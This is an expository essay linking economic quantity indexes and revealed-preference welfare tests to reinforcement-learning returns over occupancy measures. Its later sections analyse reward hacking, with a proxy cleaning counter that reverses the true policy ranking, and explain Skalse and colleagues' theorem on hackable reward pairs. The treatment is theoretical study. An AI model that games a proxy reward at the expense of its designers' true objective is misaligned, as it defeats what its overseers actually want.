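# When a rise in a linear aggregate measure implies a real improvement

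## Price-weighted quantities and expected reward as weighted sums

A linear aggregate measure is a weighted sum, a single number found by multiplying each of several quantities by a weight and adding the results. Economists compute one when they value everything a household or a country consumes at market prices. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, compute one when they calculate the system's expected reward. People commonly read a rise in either number as an improvement. Economists have worked out conditions under which that reading is right for consumption, and the question here is which of those conditions also hold for reward.

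### One consumer and two bundles

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. Its value is the sum of the quantities, each multiplied by the price of the good:

p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Diewert (1993), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, traces the practice of pricing a whole basket to William Fleetwood, Bishop of Ely, who in 1707 compared the value of money for an Oxford student of that year with its value for a student of 1460. His basket held 5 quarters of wheat, 4 hogsheads of beer and 6 yards of cloth. Fleetwood held the quantities fixed and let prices change, which gives a price index, whereas a quantity index holds prices fixed and lets quantities change.

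Suppose a consumer buys only bread and cloth. In the first year a loaf costs 2 and a yard of cloth costs 5, and the consumer buys 10 loaves and 4 yards for 40. In the second year the prices are 6 and 8, and the consumer buys 8 loaves and 6 yards for 96. Spending has more than doubled, but most of the increase comes from prices. At first-year prices the second bundle would cost 8 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 46, so the quantity index is 46/40 = 1.15.

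The bundles can also be compared at second-year prices. The first then costs 92 and the second 96, so the quantity index is about 1.04. The comparison at first-year prices is the old-weight test (the Laspeyres quantity comparison), and the one at second-year prices is the new-weight test (the Paasche quantity comparison). Diewert writes that Irving Fisher seems to have been the first to notice, in 1911, that choosing a price index also determines the quantity index, because the two must multiply to give the factor by which spending changed. Here spending grew by a factor of 2.4, the product of a quantity index of 1.15 and a price index of about 2.09.

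A single consumer is better off if they prefer the new bundle to the old one. Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a higher number to a more preferred bundle. If this consumer's utility is loaves times yards, it rises from 40 to 48, so the consumer is better off. A consumer who cares much more about bread might have a utility of loaves cubed times yards, which falls from 4,000 to 3,072 even though the quantity index is the same 1.15. A rise in the index therefore doesn't show that a consumer is better off without some link between the prices and that consumer's preferences.

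The direction of a change in the index matters more than its size. Utility numbers represent only the order of a consumer's preferences, so squaring a set of positive utility numbers changes their ratios without changing the preferences they represent. An index of 1.15 is therefore not evidence that the consumer is 15% better off. In *Beyond GDP*, a survey of alternatives to national income as a measure of welfare, Fleurbaey (2008) remarks that most of the theory linking welfare to the value of consumption concerns only the sign of the change in welfare.

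The budget set contains every bundle that the consumer can afford at given prices. In the first year, when a loaf costs 2 and a yard costs 5, a consumer with 40 to spend has a budget set of all bundles that cost 40 or less. The bundle of 8 loaves and 6 yards costs 46, so it lies outside the set.

### Policies, occupancy measures and return

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a household robot to show reward as a weighted sum. The robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, so cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns it 1 + 3 = 4. This sum has the same form as a shopping bill, with rooms in place of goods and rewards in place of prices.

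Most problems in reinforcement learning unfold over time, and the standard model for them is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state from each state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards.

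The quantities in this weighted sum are occupancies. The occupancy measure of a policy lists, for each state and action, the discounted expected number of times that the system is in that state and takes that action:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Return is linear in these numbers, and the proof is short. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of each pair times its reward. Discounting and adding over time gives

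return = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) x(s, a)

The second equality only changes the order of the two sums, so that the sum over time comes first. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that this is valid because the discounted series converges absolutely. All the information about timing and chance is now in x, and the rewards enter only as weights.

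For example, suppose a robot works in two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, and starts in the hall. At each step it either cleans the room it is in or moves to the other. Cleaning the hall gives a reward of 1, cleaning the kitchen gives 3, and moving gives 0. The discount factor is 1/2.

One policy is to go to the kitchen and clean there. The robot moves out of the hall at step 0, which contributes an occupancy of 1. It cleans the kitchen from step 1 onwards, which contributes 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The return is 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3. The returns of the other policies are calculated in the same way.

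| Policy | Clean hall | Leave hall | Clean kitchen | Leave kitchen | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the hall for ever | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Go to the kitchen and clean there | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Walk back and forth | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| In the hall, clean or leave with equal chances; in the kitchen, clean | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 8/3 |

The occupancies in each row add up to 2. Wu and colleagues prove that the total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. Some papers, such as Milosevic and Scherf's *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiply every occupancy by 1 − γ so that the total is 1. This rescales every return by the same factor without changing their order.

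The last row shows why the quantities to weight are occupancies rather than action probabilities. The robot is still in the hall at step t with probability (1/2)ᵗ, and the discount is also (1/2)ᵗ, so the hall's total occupancy is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, split equally between cleaning and leaving. The total occupancy is 2, which leaves 2/3 for the kitchen. This policy's action probabilities are halfway between those of the first two policies, but its return is 8/3, while the midpoint of their returns is 2.5. Its occupancies are one third of the first row's plus two thirds of the second's, and its return is the same weighted average of their returns.

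### The feasible set

A robot cannot have just any list of occupancies. It cannot clean the kitchen without first leaving the hall. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state the restriction as a conservation law, with one equation for each state. The total occupancy of a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states and actions:

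Σₐ x(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Here α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. In the last row of the table, the hall has an occupancy of 4/3. Starting there contributes 1, and the flow from cleaning the hall and staying put contributes 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

The feasible set consists of all lists of non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations. Every policy produces one such list, and dividing the occupancy of each action by the total for its state recovers a policy from the list. In the hall, occupancies of 2/3 and 2/3 give equal chances of cleaning and leaving. If a state has zero occupancy, the division is undefined, but the policy can choose any action there because the robot never reaches that state. The transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting distribution fully determine the set, so it does not depend on the rewards.

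Because the restrictions are linear, the feasible set of a finite problem is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a polyhedron. Its vertices, or corners, are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Wu and colleagues prove this in two steps. A deterministic policy puts zero occupancy on every action it does not choose. If its occupancy measure were a mixture of two other feasible points, both would have zeros in the same places, because occupancies cannot be negative. Their policies would then choose the same actions, so the two points would be the same. Conversely, every vertex is the unique best point for some reward function, and every reward function has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so every vertex must belong to a deterministic policy.

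The two-room robot has four deterministic policies, but two of them keep it in the hall forever and differ only in what it would do in the kitchen, so they have the same occupancy measure. The feasible set is therefore a triangle whose vertices are the first three rows of the table. The policy in the last row lies on one of its edges. A policy that gives every action a positive probability in both rooms lies in the interior, where small moves are possible in every direction that the flow equations permit. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general dimension of the feasible set as the number of states times one less than the number of actions. Here that is 2 × 1 = 2, although each occupancy measure has four entries.

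Finding the policy with the highest return means maximising a linear function over this polytope. This is an ordinary linear program, so some vertex always attains the maximum. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that vertices and deterministic policies also match for undiscounted long-run averages, provided that the system settles into a single recurring group of states under every policy.

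### Rewards that rank policies alike

Different reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, just as quoting all prices in pence instead of pounds doesn't change which of two bundles costs more.

A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′. Along any path, the potential added at one step is subtracted at the next, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Since the policy does not affect the starting state, the order of policies stays the same, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains.

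In the two-room example, let the hall have a potential of 2 and the kitchen a potential of 4. The shaping term for staying in the hall is 1/2 × 2 − 2 = −1, so the reward for cleaning the hall drops from 1 to 0. The reward for leaving the hall stays at 0. The reward for cleaning the kitchen drops from 3 to 1, and the reward for leaving it drops from 0 to −3. Although the rewards change by different amounts, the returns of the first three policies in the table all fall by 2, the potential of the hall, going from 2, 3 and 0 to 0, 1 and −2.

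Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward can make a policy optimal that was not optimal before. For one fixed environment, *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) cites the result that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and a third operation turns one into the other. The third operation changes rewards that also depend on the next state, without changing the expected reward of any state and action, so it has no effect on rewards that depend only on state and action, as here. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) puts this another way, stating that adding a reward preserves the order of policies, whatever the original reward was, exactly when every policy is optimal under the added reward alone.

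Shaping works because every feasible occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations, so adding a multiple of one equation's coefficients to the rewards changes every return by the same constant. With two states, there are two equations and two potentials to choose. Bundles of goods satisfy no such equations, so two price lists rank all possible bundles alike only if one list is a positive multiple of the other. A ranking of policies therefore constrains individual rewards less than a ranking of bundles constrains individual prices. For example, two reward functions can rank policies alike even if one gives a reward of 0 for cleaning the hall and the other gives 1.

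A designer has to get the ranking right but often cannot write it down exactly. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy reward is what the designer measures or optimises instead. Karwowski and colleagues argue that in practice it is often more appropriate to treat a reward function as a proxy than as the definition of the goal. In the two-room robot example, suppose the rewards of 1 and 3 are the true ones, and the designer installs a counter that adds 1 for each step of cleaning in either room. The counter gives 2 for staying in the hall and 1 for going to the kitchen, which reverses the true order. Skalse and colleagues use the term "hackable pair" for a true reward and a proxy that disagree in this way about some change of policy.

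### The two cases side by side

| | Consumption | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Amounts of each good | Occupancies of each state and action |
| Weights | Prices | Rewards, often proxy rewards |
| Weighted sum | Value of the bundle | Return of the policy |
| What is possible | Budget set | Feasible set |
| What counts as better | Higher utility | A higher value of the true objective |

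The algebra in the two columns is the same, but the entries arise in different ways. The economic conditions depend on some of the facts about how the entries arise.

Market prices arise from choices, or at least consumers respond to them. A consumer whose utility is loaves times yards, with 40 to spend at prices of 2 per loaf and 5 per yard, will buy 10 loaves and 4 yards. At that bundle the consumer would give up 2.5 loaves for one more yard, which matches the ratio of the prices. An economist who observes the purchase can therefore learn something about preferences from the prices. But a designer sets reward weights before the robot does anything. The counter in the two-room example weights both rooms equally because that was easy to build, not because anyone chose between hall and kitchen. Later observations of the robot show how well it optimises the counter but give no evidence about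 what the designer wanted.

The consumer's spending also rose from 40 to 96 between the first year and the second while both prices changed, so the set of affordable bundles changed along with the choice. With enough extra income, the consumer could have bought more of both bread and cloth. The robot's feasible set, by contrast, stays the same as long as the environment, the discount factor and the starting state do. Its occupancies always add up to 2, so more of one activity means less of another, and return can improve only by reallocating that total.

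Finally, utility is usually curved, whereas return is linear in occupancies. For the consumer above, a yard of cloth is worth 2.5 loaves at the first bundle but only about 1.33 at the second, where cloth is more plentiful and bread scarcer. Under the robot's true reward, a step of cleaning the kitchen is worth three steps of cleaning the hall (after discounting), however much of either the robot has already done. If the true objective is a reward function, both it and the proxy are linear in the same occupancies, but not every objective is a reward function. Milosevic and Scherf list objectives that are not linear in occupancies, including exploring widely and imitating an expert. A householder who wants both rooms kept tolerably clean, and for whom a tenth step in the kitchen matters less than the first, also has a curved objective, and no fixed set of rewards for the four pairs of room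 and action reproduces it.

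## What a rise at old or new prices shows about a consumer's welfare

In the bread and cloth example, the consumer whose utility is loaves cubed times yards lost only because the example gave them a bundle they would not have chosen, 8 loaves and 6 yards. With 96 to spend at prices of 6 per loaf and 8 per yard, they would have bought 12 loaves and 3 yards, and their utility would have risen from 4,000 to 5,184. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people prefer from what they choose.

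We can tell without prices that a consumer is better off if they have more of one good and no less of any other, provided they want the goods. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, calls this dominance, and notes that it cannot rank two bundles when each contains more of some good than the other. Such mixed changes are common. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, observes that one crop often has a better harvest than last year while another has a worse one, and that an improvement in making one good can reduce the output of another.

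### The argument from choice

Let q be the old bundle, which the consumer bought at old prices p, and let q′ be the new bundle, bought at new prices p′. The argument has four premises:

1. The consumer ranks bundles in the same order in both years.
2. Whatever bundle the consumer has, they would prefer some other bundle very close to it. Economists call this local non-satiation.
3. Each year the consumer buys a bundle that they rank at least as high as any other they could have bought.
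4. Each year the consumer could have bought any bundle that cost no more than they spent.

Suppose first that the new bundle costs more than the old one at new prices, so that p′ · q′ > p′ · q. By premise 4, the consumer could have bought the old bundle in the second year and had money left over. They could therefore have afforded a nearby bundle that they like better than the old one, which exists by premise 2. They bought q′ instead, so by premise 3 they rank q′ at least as high as the nearby bundle, and therefore above q. By premise 1, they would have ranked q′ above q in the first year as well. Passing the new-weight test is therefore sufficient for an improvement.

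Now suppose the consumer is better off, so that they rank q′ above q. They couldn't have afforded q′ in the first year, because then they wouldn't have chosen q. At first-year prices, q′ must therefore have cost more than they spent, so p · q′ > p · q. A rise at old prices is thus necessary for an improvement, but it isn't sufficient, because a bundle the consumer couldn't afford in the first year can still be worse than the one they had.

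A fall at old prices proves that the new bundle is worse for the consumer, who could have bought it in the first year with money to spare but chose the old one.

Non-satiation affects only how strong the conclusions are. Someone who has no use for more than 4 units of any good gains nothing by moving from 4 of each to 5 of each, although the value of the bundle rises at any prices. Without premise 2, the new-weight test still shows that the consumer is no worse off.

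The two results also imply that a consumer who passes the new-weight test must pass the old-weight test. Suppose someone buys 1 apple and 5 pears in a year when apples cost 1 and pears cost 3, then buys 5 apples and 1 pear in a later year when the prices are swapped. They spend 16 each year, and each year the other bundle would have cost only 8. The comparison at old prices implies that they are worse off, but the comparison at new prices implies that they are better off. Pigou concludes that this contradiction cannot arise if tastes are fixed, because the same tastes determine both purchases.

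### A worked example

Suppose a consumer's utility from x units of one good and y units of another is √(xy). In the first year both prices are 1, and the consumer spends 8 on the bundle (4, 4), which has a utility of 4. A consumer with this utility always spends half their money on each good, so we can work out the relative prices at which they would buy a given bundle. For example, they buy (9, 1) when the second good costs nine times as much as the first. The table compares three possible bundles for the second year with (4, 4).

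| New bundle | New prices | Cost at old prices, old bundle → new | Cost at new prices, old bundle → new | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | (1, 9) | 8 → 10 | 40 → 18 | 4 → 3 |
| (9, 2) | (2, 9) | 8 → 11 | 44 → 36 | 4 → 4.24 |
| (8, 3) | (3, 8) | 8 → 11 | 44 → 48 | 4 → 4.90 |

All three bundles cost more than the old one at old prices, but the consumer is worse off with (9, 1) and better off with (9, 2) and (8, 3). Only (8, 3) passes the new-weight test. The bundle (9, 2) fails it, since it costs less than the old one at its own prices, but is still an improvement, so passing the test is not necessary for a gain. Both (9, 1) and (9, 2) show a rise at old prices and a fall at new ones, but they have opposite effects on the consumer, so prices and quantities alone cannot show whether the consumer gained when this pattern occurs.

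Even a larger rise at old prices doesn't guarantee that the consumer is better off. The bundle (31, ½) costs 31.5 at old prices, almost four times as much as (4, 4), but its utility is lower, at about 3.94.

### Why the inference runs one way

An indifference curve joins bundles that a consumer ranks equally. The curve through (4, 4) contains every bundle with xy = 16, including (2, 8), (8, 2) and (16, 1). It bends towards the origin because the less a consumer has of the second good, the more of the first they want in exchange for giving up another unit. A consumer who goes from 4 units of the second good to 2 needs 4 extra units of the first to be equally well off, and one who then goes from 2 to 1 needs another 8.

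In the first year the consumer can buy any bundle on or below the budget line x + y = 8. This line touches the curve at (4, 4) and lies below it everywhere else, so any bundle below the line is also below the curve, and the consumer likes it less than (4, 4). A bundle above the line may lie on either side of the curve. At x = 9, the height of the curve is about 1.78, so (9, 1) lies between the line and the curve, while (9, 2) lies above both.

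We can understand the new-weight test by drawing the same picture around the new bundle. The budget line through (8, 3) is 3x + 8y = 48. Its height at x = 4 is 4.5, so the old bundle (4, 4) lies below the line and must be worse than (8, 3). The budget line through (9, 2) is 2x + 9y = 36, and its height at x = 4 is about 3.1. The old bundle lies above this line, so it costs more than (9, 2), but the consumer likes it less because it lies below the indifference curve through (9, 2), whose height at x = 4 is 4.5.

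In both pictures, the other bundle is worse if it costs less than the chosen bundle at the prices the consumer faced when choosing. If it costs more, we can't tell whether it is better or worse. A rise in value therefore proves an improvement only when it is measured at the new prices, because the new bundle is the one chosen at those prices.

The more sharply an indifference curve bends, the less reliable the budget line is as a guide to welfare. Left and right shoes are an extreme case, because one is useless without the other. Someone who goes from 4 of each to 100 left shoes and 3 right shoes has one fewer usable pair, although the new collection costs far more at old prices. At the other extreme, if the indifference curves are straight and the consumer buys some of both goods, the budget line lies along one of the curves, so a rise at old prices is both necessary and sufficient for an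 improvement.

The proofs in the previous part used only the fact that the consumer chose the bundle, without assuming any particular shape for the curves. Curvature explains why a better bundle can fail the new-weight test and why a worse one can pass the old-weight test.

### Inconclusive pairs and the size of a gain

Inconclusive cases are not rare, and Fleurbaey lists them among the weaknesses of the approach. Measured along the line x + y = 11, about 69% of the bundles that cost 11 at old prices are better than (4, 4). If the consumer buys each bundle at prices that make it their best choice, the new-weight test identifies about 52% of the bundles as better. The other 48% pass the old-weight test but fail the new-weight test, and about a third of those are improvements. The gap between the two tests narrows as the changes become smaller.

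In this example the two tests and the utility comparison correspond to three kinds of average. At old prices the quantity index is the ordinary average of x and y, divided by 4. At the new bundle's own prices, which are proportional to (y, x), it is

2xy / 4(x + y)

which is the harmonic mean of x and y, divided by 4. Utility is the geometric mean, √(xy). The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is never more than their geometric mean, which is never more than their ordinary average. For the bundle (8, 3) the three are about 4.36, 4.90 and 5.5. The new-weight test therefore asks for more than is needed to show an improvement, and the old-weight test asks for less.

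The size of a rise at new prices is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. Suppose the consumer could go from (4, 4) either to (5, 5), bought at prices (1, 1), or to (12, 3), bought at prices (1, 4). The quantity index at new prices is 10/8 = 1.25 for (5, 5) and 24/20 = 1.2 for (12, 3). But the utilities are 5 and 6, so the consumer prefers (12, 3), which has the smaller index. The indexes can therefore rank two improvements in the wrong order, a problem that doesn't depend on utility's lack of natural units.

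Economists can bound the size of a change in welfare if they add an assumption that the proofs about its direction don't need. The assumption is that, at given prices, a consumer buys goods in the same proportions whatever their income. The two quantity indexes then bracket the proportion by which the old bundle would have to grow to be as good as the new one. The consumer in the example satisfies this assumption, but it is a strong one. Pigou remarks that a man does not buy goods in the same proportions with £100 as with £99. Afriat (1972), in *The Theory of International Comparisons of Real Income and Prices*, shows that without the assumption, a price index based on new quantities can't be relied on as the bound it is traditionally taken to be, and complains that index theorists rarely acknowledge relying on it.

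### From Pigou to Samuelson

Both comparisons began as ways of measuring prices. According to Diewert, Laspeyres proposed in 1871 to price the old quantities, and Paasche proposed in 1874 to price the new ones. Economists later used the same two weightings to compare quantities and to ask whether people had become better off.

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou set out a theory of economic welfare in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) and *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A central idea was the national dividend, the goods and services available for a country to consume. To say when a dividend had grown, he started with one person whose tastes were fixed. Sen quotes him as saying that this person's dividend is greater in the second period if they want the items added to it more than the items taken away.

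Pigou knew that this was not quite a statement about welfare. *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend* (Aldrich, 2023) describes a 1903 paper in which Pigou noted that prices measure how strongly people desire things, whereas ethics is concerned with the pleasure they get. He concluded that the difference had no practical significance in the most important cases.

*Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* describes Samuelson's 1938 paper on consumer behaviour as an attempt to remove every concept that did not correspond to something observable. He replaced utility with a requirement of consistency. If a consumer buys one bundle when they could have afforded another, they may buy the other only when they cannot afford the first. The purchases of apples and pears above break this rule. This rule alone can show that someone's choices are consistent, but to conclude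 that the person is better off, we must also assume that their choices reflect their welfare.

In 1940 John Hicks asked why statisticians should value a country's income at market prices, and he began his answer with an individual. If a person's new purchases cost more at new prices than their old purchases would have, they could have repeated the old ones but chose not to. Hicks then applied this new-weight test to groups, where distribution complicates the inference. He returned to the subject in 1958 and 1981 with different measures of real income. Chiodi and Ditta (1999), in *Hicks's Valuation of Social income*, argue that no measure of social income can be independent of its purpose.

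Samuelson returned to the question in *Evaluation of Real National Income* (1950). By his definition, which Sen quotes, a person's real income rises when they move to a bundle higher on their own preference map. The definition does not refer to prices, so it separates the improvement from the price comparisons economists use as evidence for it.

Pigou restated the test for one person in 1951, crediting Samuelson's 1950 paper with correcting a mistake in *The Economics of Welfare*. He asks how much of the old pattern of consumption a person could buy with their new income. In the example, the consumer who buys (8, 3) for 48 could have bought 48/44 of the old bundle, or about 4.36 units of each good. Since this is more than the old 4 units of each, they are better off. The consumer who buys (9, 2) could have bought only about 3.27 units of each, and their first-year income of 8 would have bought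 only 8/11 of (9, 2). In each year, this consumer's income was too small to buy the other year's bundle, and Pigou concludes that no inference is possible in such a case.

### Supporting prices without a market choice

The argument so far applies only if the consumer chose the new bundle freely at market prices. Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, developed a variant that replaces this requirement with an assumption about the shape of preferences. As Fleurbaey explains it, if preferences are convex, every bundle has supporting prices, which are prices at which any cheaper bundle is worse. Supporting prices need not be market prices, and some of the goods need not be for sale at all.

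A consumer's preferences are convex if mixing two bundles that are each at least as good as a third always gives a bundle that is also at least as good as the third. The bundles that the consumer ranks at least as high as (8, 3) then form a region without dents, with (8, 3) on its edge. A straight line (or a plane, with more than two goods) can therefore pass through (8, 3) with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the supporting prices. At those prices, every bundle in the region costs at least as much as (8, 3), so any bundle that costs less is worse.

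For the utility √(xy), the supporting prices at (x, y) are proportional to (y, x). At (8, 3) they are (3, 8), the same as the market prices at which the consumer would choose that bundle. But the reasoning also works if the consumer was given the bundle instead of buying it. At prices (3, 8), the new bundle costs 48 and the old one costs 44, so the consumer has gained.

Convexity excludes some preferences. Suppose a consumer cares only about the larger of the two quantities, perhaps because the goods are two hobbies and only the one they practise most gives them satisfaction. This consumer prefers both (5, 0) and (0, 5) to (4, 4), and at any prices the cheaper of the two costs less than (4, 4), so no prices can support (4, 4). This problem does not arise in the original argument, because such a consumer would not buy (4, 4).

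The variant covers more cases, but less evidence is available for applying it. If a consumer buys freely, market prices serve as the supporting prices, and no one has to ask about preferences. Otherwise, an economist must find out in some other way how much of one good the person would give up for a little more of another.

### What happens when a premise fails

Suppose prices are (1, 1) in both years, and the consumer with utility √(xy) goes from spending 8 on (4, 4) to spending 10 on (9, 1). Since prices haven't changed, the two tests are the same. The quantity index rises by 25%, but the consumer's utility falls from 4 to 3. A consumer who satisfied all four premises would have bought (5, 5) instead.

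An economist who saw only the prices and purchases would have no reason to suspect a problem. A different consumer, with fixed tastes and less desire for the second good as their income grows, might buy the same bundles and be better off. For the consumer in the example, there are at least three possible explanations.

One is that tastes changed. If the consumer's utility in the second year is x^0.9 · y^0.1, then (9, 1) is their best choice. It is better than (4, 4) by their new tastes, with a utility of about 7.2 against 4, but worse by their old tastes. The new-weight test uses only the choice made in the second year, so it still gives the right answer by the new tastes but no longer supports any claim about the old ones.

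A consumer can move to a bundle they prefer and still get less satisfaction. Sen describes a person who ranks bundles in the same order in both periods but gets less utility from every bundle in the second. Suppose the utility of each bundle halves between the two years. A consumer who goes from (4, 4) to (8, 3) passes the new-weight test and prefers the new bundle in both years, but their utility falls from 4 to about 2.45. Pigou makes a similar point about habit, using two otherwise identical undergraduates touring the Continent, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels. He doubts that the richer one has a better time once each is used to their circumstances. The test compares bundles by a person's ranking of them, so it cannot detect a general change in the capacity for enjoyment.

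Another explanation is rationing. Suppose the government allows each person only 1 unit of the second good in the second year. The consumer spends 1 on that good and the remaining 9 on the other. They would rather have had (4, 4), which costs 8, but they weren't allowed to buy it. Premise 4 fails here, so the fact that (4, 4) was cheaper doesn't show that the consumer could have bought it.

Lifting a ration has the opposite effect. Suppose the consumer buys (9, 1) under the ration in the first year and freely chooses (4, 4) in the second. The value of their purchases falls from 10 to 8, but their utility rises from 3 to 4. A ration can therefore invalidate a favourable new-weight test if it applies in the second year, or an unfavourable old-weight test if it applies in the first.

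Supporting prices correct both errors. At (9, 1) the consumer would give up about 9 units of the first good for one more unit of the second, so the supporting prices are (1, 9) even though the market prices are equal. At these supporting prices, the value of consumption falls from 40 to 18 when rationing begins and rises from 18 to 40 when it ends, so the comparison no longer suggests a gain in the first case or a loss in the second. These changes still don't prove whether the consumer's welfare rose or fell.

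The third explanation is that the consumer made a mistake, perhaps after an advertisement exaggerated the merits of the first good. Pigou accepts choice as evidence of what a person expects to find satisfying, but adds that the things people desire sometimes disappoint them. The new-weight test depends on the consumer choosing well in the second year, not on how they came to have the old bundle, so a mistake in the first year does not invalidate it.

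The result can still hold if the consumer makes small mistakes. Afriat points out that no real person has exact and unchanging wants or allocates spending down to the last penny, and he treats such departures as inefficiency, measured in money. In the example, the consumer buys (8, 3) for 48 at prices where the old bundle would cost 44. Suppose the consumer chooses imperfectly, but always ends up with something at least as good as any bundle costing up to 95% of what they spend. That limit is 45.6, and the old bundle costs less, so the consumer is better off. If the figure were 90%, the limit would be 43.2 and the test would be inconclusive. The margin by which a bundle passes the test therefore indicates how much spending the consumer could waste without changing the conclusion, though not how much they gained.

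Goods without a price cause a different error, because the sum leaves them out. Suppose a worker has 16 waking hours a day, earns 1 an hour, and has utility equal to √(xy) times their hours of leisure. They choose to work 8 hours and spend the 8 they earn on (4, 4). Their employer then requires 10 hours a day at the same wage, and they buy (5, 5). The value of their purchases rises from 8 to 10 at unchanged prices, but their leisure falls from 8 hours to 6, and their utility falls from 4 × 8 = 32 to 5 × 6 = 30.

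Counting leisure at the wage removes the apparent gain. The total was 8 + 8 = 16 and is now 10 + 6 = 16. Since the worker chose their hours freely in the first year, and a rise at old prices is necessary for an improvement, they cannot be better off. Fleurbaey notes that both versions of the revealed preference argument value leisure at a person's net wage, and sees no objection to this as long as nobody uses the result to compare people.

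The wage is a suitable price for leisure only where people can choose their hours. In the second year the worker can't, and would give up more than 1 unit of spending to get an hour back. People may be unable to choose how much clean air or how quiet a street they have in either year. Nordhaus and Tobin's 1972 measure of household consumption, which Fleurbaey cites, included goods that are not for sale and valued them at market prices or at what consumers gave up to have them.

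## Imperfect rewards when the true reward is also linear

The consumer tests compared a linear sum with a utility function that was usually curved. If the true objective in reinforcement learning is also a reward function, both sides of the comparison are linear. The mathematics is then simpler than in the consumer's case, but the weights must be more accurate.

### Hackable pairs

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the returns of a policy π under two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call the two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

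J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A pair is not hackable just because two policies tie under one reward and differ strictly under the other.

The definition treats the two rewards alike, although a designer optimises the proxy and cares about the true reward. Counting only policy changes that raise the proxy return would give the same definition, because if the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, switching to the policy with the higher proxy return lowers the true return.

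A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives all of them the same return. A trivial reward is unhackable with every other reward, because it never ranks one policy strictly above another. Their main result, Theorem 1, is that if a set of policies contains an open set, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable with each other on that set must be equivalent on it, whatever the transition probabilities are. A set of policies is open if every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in it. The policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set, so the theorem applies to the set of all policies.

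Short summaries of the theorem tend to omit cases it allows. The paper's abstract states that two rewards can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one is constant, which leaves out equivalent rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an unhackable proxy as one that equals the true reward up to scaling, which leaves out potential-based shaping.

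### Why different directions must disagree

The feasible set lies in a flat space, such as the plane that contains the two-room robot's triangle. We can split any reward function into a part that lies along this space and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds the same amount to every return, so it doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies. The other part, the projected reward, points in the direction within the space in which return rises fastest. It is zero only if the reward is trivial.

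Scale the two projected rewards to length one, and call them u for the true reward and v for the proxy. If u = v, the two rewards are equivalent. If u ≠ v, consider a small step in the direction d = v − u. The changes in return have the signs of

v · d = 1 − u · v > 0

u · d = u · v − 1 < 0

Both inequalities hold because u · v, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, is less than 1 unless the arrows coincide. A small enough step along d from any interior point therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

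The proof also needs a policy in the set that produces the occupancies at the end of this step, and Skalse and colleagues show that there is one. Within an open set of policies, every state has a positive occupancy, so the map from policies to occupancies is one-to-one as well as continuous. By invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, such a map turns an open set of policies into an open set of occupancies within the flat space. A small enough move in any direction along that space therefore ends at occupancies that some policy in the set produces.

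A shorter argument works for the set of all policies. Suppose a non-trivial pair is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Before starting, the robot tosses a biased coin to choose which of these two policies to follow throughout, picking the best with probability λ. Any other policy has the same true return as this mixture for some value λ = a, and the same proxy return for some value λ = b. If a and b differed, a mixture with λ halfway between them would have a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the pair would be hackable. So a and b must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards therefore rank all policies alike.

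Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that may change over time. Because the feasible set is convex, each mixture has the same occupancies as some ordinary policy, so the argument also covers the set of all ordinary policies. It does not cover smaller open sets, which may not contain the mixtures.
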